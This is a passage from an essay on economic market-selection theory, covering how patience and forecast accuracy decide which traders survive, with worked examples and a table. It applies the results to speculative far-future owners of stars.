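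The interest rate brings this about. Suppose the most patient household discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and the next at 2 per cent. At any interest rate above 1 per cent, the first household keeps saving, and the extra capital pushes the rate down. Once the rate has fallen to 1 per cent, the return is too low to make delaying spending worthwhile for the second household, so it sells its capital and spends the proceeds until it has none left.

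Becker's proof also left open whether an economy would reach the steady state. Later researchers studied models where households decide at separate dates, and found economies that cycle or fluctuate chaotically, and one in which the most patient household keeps running out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that in Ramsey's version, where time is continuous, the most patient household always owns all the capital after some finite time.

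The ban on borrowing protects impatient households. They keep their wages, although these may be no more than subsistence if workers can multiply freely. In 1982 Truman Bewley studied an economy where households can borrow against their future earnings, and found that all but the most patient eventually consume nothing.

### Patience and accuracy

Wealth also moves from owners who forecast badly to those who forecast well. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders, if some have correct expectations, only those traders survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any bounded economy with complete markets. In a bounded economy, total consumption stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. Markets are complete if, for every possible future event, people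 can buy and sell claims that pay only if it happens.

Each trader then has a survival index, which Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give for events that occur independently with fixed odds:

s = log β − Σ p log(p/q).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, p is the true probability of each possible event and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum runs over all the events that could occur in a period. It is zero if the trader's probabilities are right and increases as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the economy vanishes, meaning its consumption falls towards zero.

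If two traders have the same beliefs, their indices differ only because of patience. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the difference is about 0.01015. If both have logarithmic utility and start with equal consumption, the ratio of the first trader's consumption to the second's after t periods is (0.99/0.98)ᵗ, or about e raised to the power 0.01015t. After 1,000 periods, the first trader consumes about 25,650 times as much as the second.

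Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose an event happens in half of all periods and doesn't affect total output. One trader knows the odds and divides its investments equally between claims that pay if the event happens and claims that pay if it doesn't. Another puts the chance at 60 per cent and divides its investments 60 to 40. If they are equally patient, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by 1.2 whenever the event happens and by 0.8 whenever it doesn't. After one period of each kind, the second trader has 96 per cent of its former relative wealth, an average loss of about 2 per cent a period.

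| Trader | Discount factor | Belief (truth: 50%) | Cost of error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 50% | 0 | −0.0101 |
| B | 0.99 | 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |
| C | 0.98 | 50% | 0 | −0.0202 |
| D | 0.99 | 60% | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

Trader A drives out all the others. Without A, B would win, and C would vanish despite its perfect forecasts. Market prices would then settle at B's mistaken odds.

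### What growth and births would change

The theorem suits a civilization at its physical limits better than a growing one. In a bounded economy, how quickly a trader's satisfaction levels off as consumption rises affects only the speed of the process. If both traders' satisfaction were −1/c instead of the logarithm of consumption c, the ratio after 1,000 periods would be about 160 instead of 25,650, but the same trader would win.

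Growth can change which owner wins. Suppose the impatient owner's satisfaction rises with the square root of its consumption, while the patient owner's is still logarithmic. The square root levels off more slowly, so the impatient owner is more willing to postpone consumption for the high interest in a growing economy. Blume and Easley's formula for such economies adds half the growth rate to its index. If output grows by 3 per cent a period, its index rises from −0.0202 to −0.0052, above the patient owner's −0.0101, and the impatient owner ends up with nearly everything. If growth falls below about 2 per cent, the patient owner wins.

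*Market selection in large economies* (2019) adds a complication for a galaxy with trillions of owners. When each trader is a negligible part of the economy, one trader's consumption can multiply without limit even though total consumption is fixed, so the shape of the trader's preferences matters again.

Births and deaths can stop this kind of selection. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new agents keep arriving and nobody lives long enough to profit from better forecasts. The rich are those who were right in the past. Immortal owners would live long enough to profit, so a ban on births may strengthen selection through trade even though it stops one family from outbreeding another.

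They would also have time for tiny differences in patience to matter, just as tiny differences in efficiency matter between rival societies. But this kind of selection stops once all the remaining owners are equally patient and hold the same beliefs. Designers who gave every agent exactly the same patience could reach that point at once.

### When owners keep their shares

Incomplete markets can let less accurate forecasters win. Blume and Easley describe two traders who can save only by buying one asset. One knows that the asset will double their money, while the other believes it will triple it. The optimist saves more because of the higher return it expects. In ten periods, the well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2 per cent. That trader could profit by betting against the optimist's forecast, but no such bet is available. Blume and Easley admit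 that the example is contrived, but it shows that missing markets can change which traits win without stopping selection.

Shares are safer if owners cannot sell or pledge their holdings. If the law lets an owner promise away at most half of each future period's starlight, its consumption can never fall below half of what its star yields.

An owner can also decline to trade. Blume and Easley describe Scott Condie's analysis of a trader that is unsure of the odds and judges every plan by the worst odds it considers possible. If its income is certain and total output carries no risk, it may refuse every bet and so survive alongside a trader with perfect forecasts. If total output is risky, the unsure trader vanishes, at least when the true odds lie well inside the range it considers possible.

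Refusing to trade protects a flow such as starlight better than it protects a stock. If the first two owners start with equal stores of energy, have no contact with each other and have logarithmic utility, the patient one uses 1 per cent of its remaining store each period and the impatient one uses 2 per cent. After 1,000 periods, the patient owner has about 25,650 times as much left.

Owners at different stars could trade even though energy is hard to ship between them, because a debtor could pay by running its creditor's programs on its own star and sending back the results. Trade between groups of galaxies would become impossible once they had lost contact. Each group would then have its own most patient owner, and different groups could keep different values. The economist Stephen Enke similarly limited his 1951 argument about the survival of firms to those in active competition, excluding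 "isolated monopolies" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

### What the patient spend it on

The survival index does not depend on what an owner consumes. An owner who loves music and one who builds monuments to itself do equally well if they are equally patient and accurate. Trade therefore threatens music far less than a race for territory does, because in a race every unit spent on music slows expansion. Agents that planned to expand first and spend later would be well suited to such a race.

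The neutrality has a limit, because some agents consume nothing. An expansion-only agent, which puts everything it earns into buying more, saves more of its wealth than any owner who enjoys even a little of theirs. In the work on trading rules that Blume and Easley survey, the trader who saves the largest fraction of its wealth and bets at the true odds eventually owns everything. But an expansion-only agent can buy only from owners who are willing to sell, and its payments would fund their consumption, such as music, until they had nothing left to sell.

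An agent that values every extra star equally can also ruin itself, because it should stake all it has on any bet with favourable odds. Suppose it can repeatedly bet at even money on something that happens 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything multiplies its average wealth by 1.2 each round, but leaves it with a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing after ten rounds. If it instead stakes a fifth of its wealth each time, its wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a round. Blume and Easley credit Leo Breiman with the general result that those who maximize the average logarithm of their returns have an advantage in long-run survival.

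Selection for accuracy has drawbacks. Among traders who revise their beliefs correctly as evidence comes in, those who begin with more unknowns to estimate learn more slowly and are driven out. With logarithmic utility, one extra unknown leaves a trader with about a thousandth of the wealth of a trader without it after a million periods, so open-mindedness is a handicap even when it leads to the truth. Selection can also make prices less accurate by removing variety in beliefs. If the true chance of an event is 50 per cent and two equally rich traders put it at 45 and 55, their errors cancel and the market price is right. A third trader who puts it at 52 will drive both of them out, and the price will then settle at 52. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this general point about models that select only the most accurate agent.

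The clearest losers are owners who want to spend early. They might think that relieving suffering cannot wait, or simply prefer a festival this year to a larger one in a thousand years. A single immortal owner of this kind may have little to complain about, because it enjoyed its extra third of a unit at the start and judged the trade worthwhile. But in a community whose members change, later members would inherit the debt without having enjoyed the loan. They would have every reason to refuse to repay it, which would bring back the problem of defending property. A community could spare them this by making its stars impossible to sell or pledge, but its first members would then have to give up the early consumption that borrowing would have allowed.
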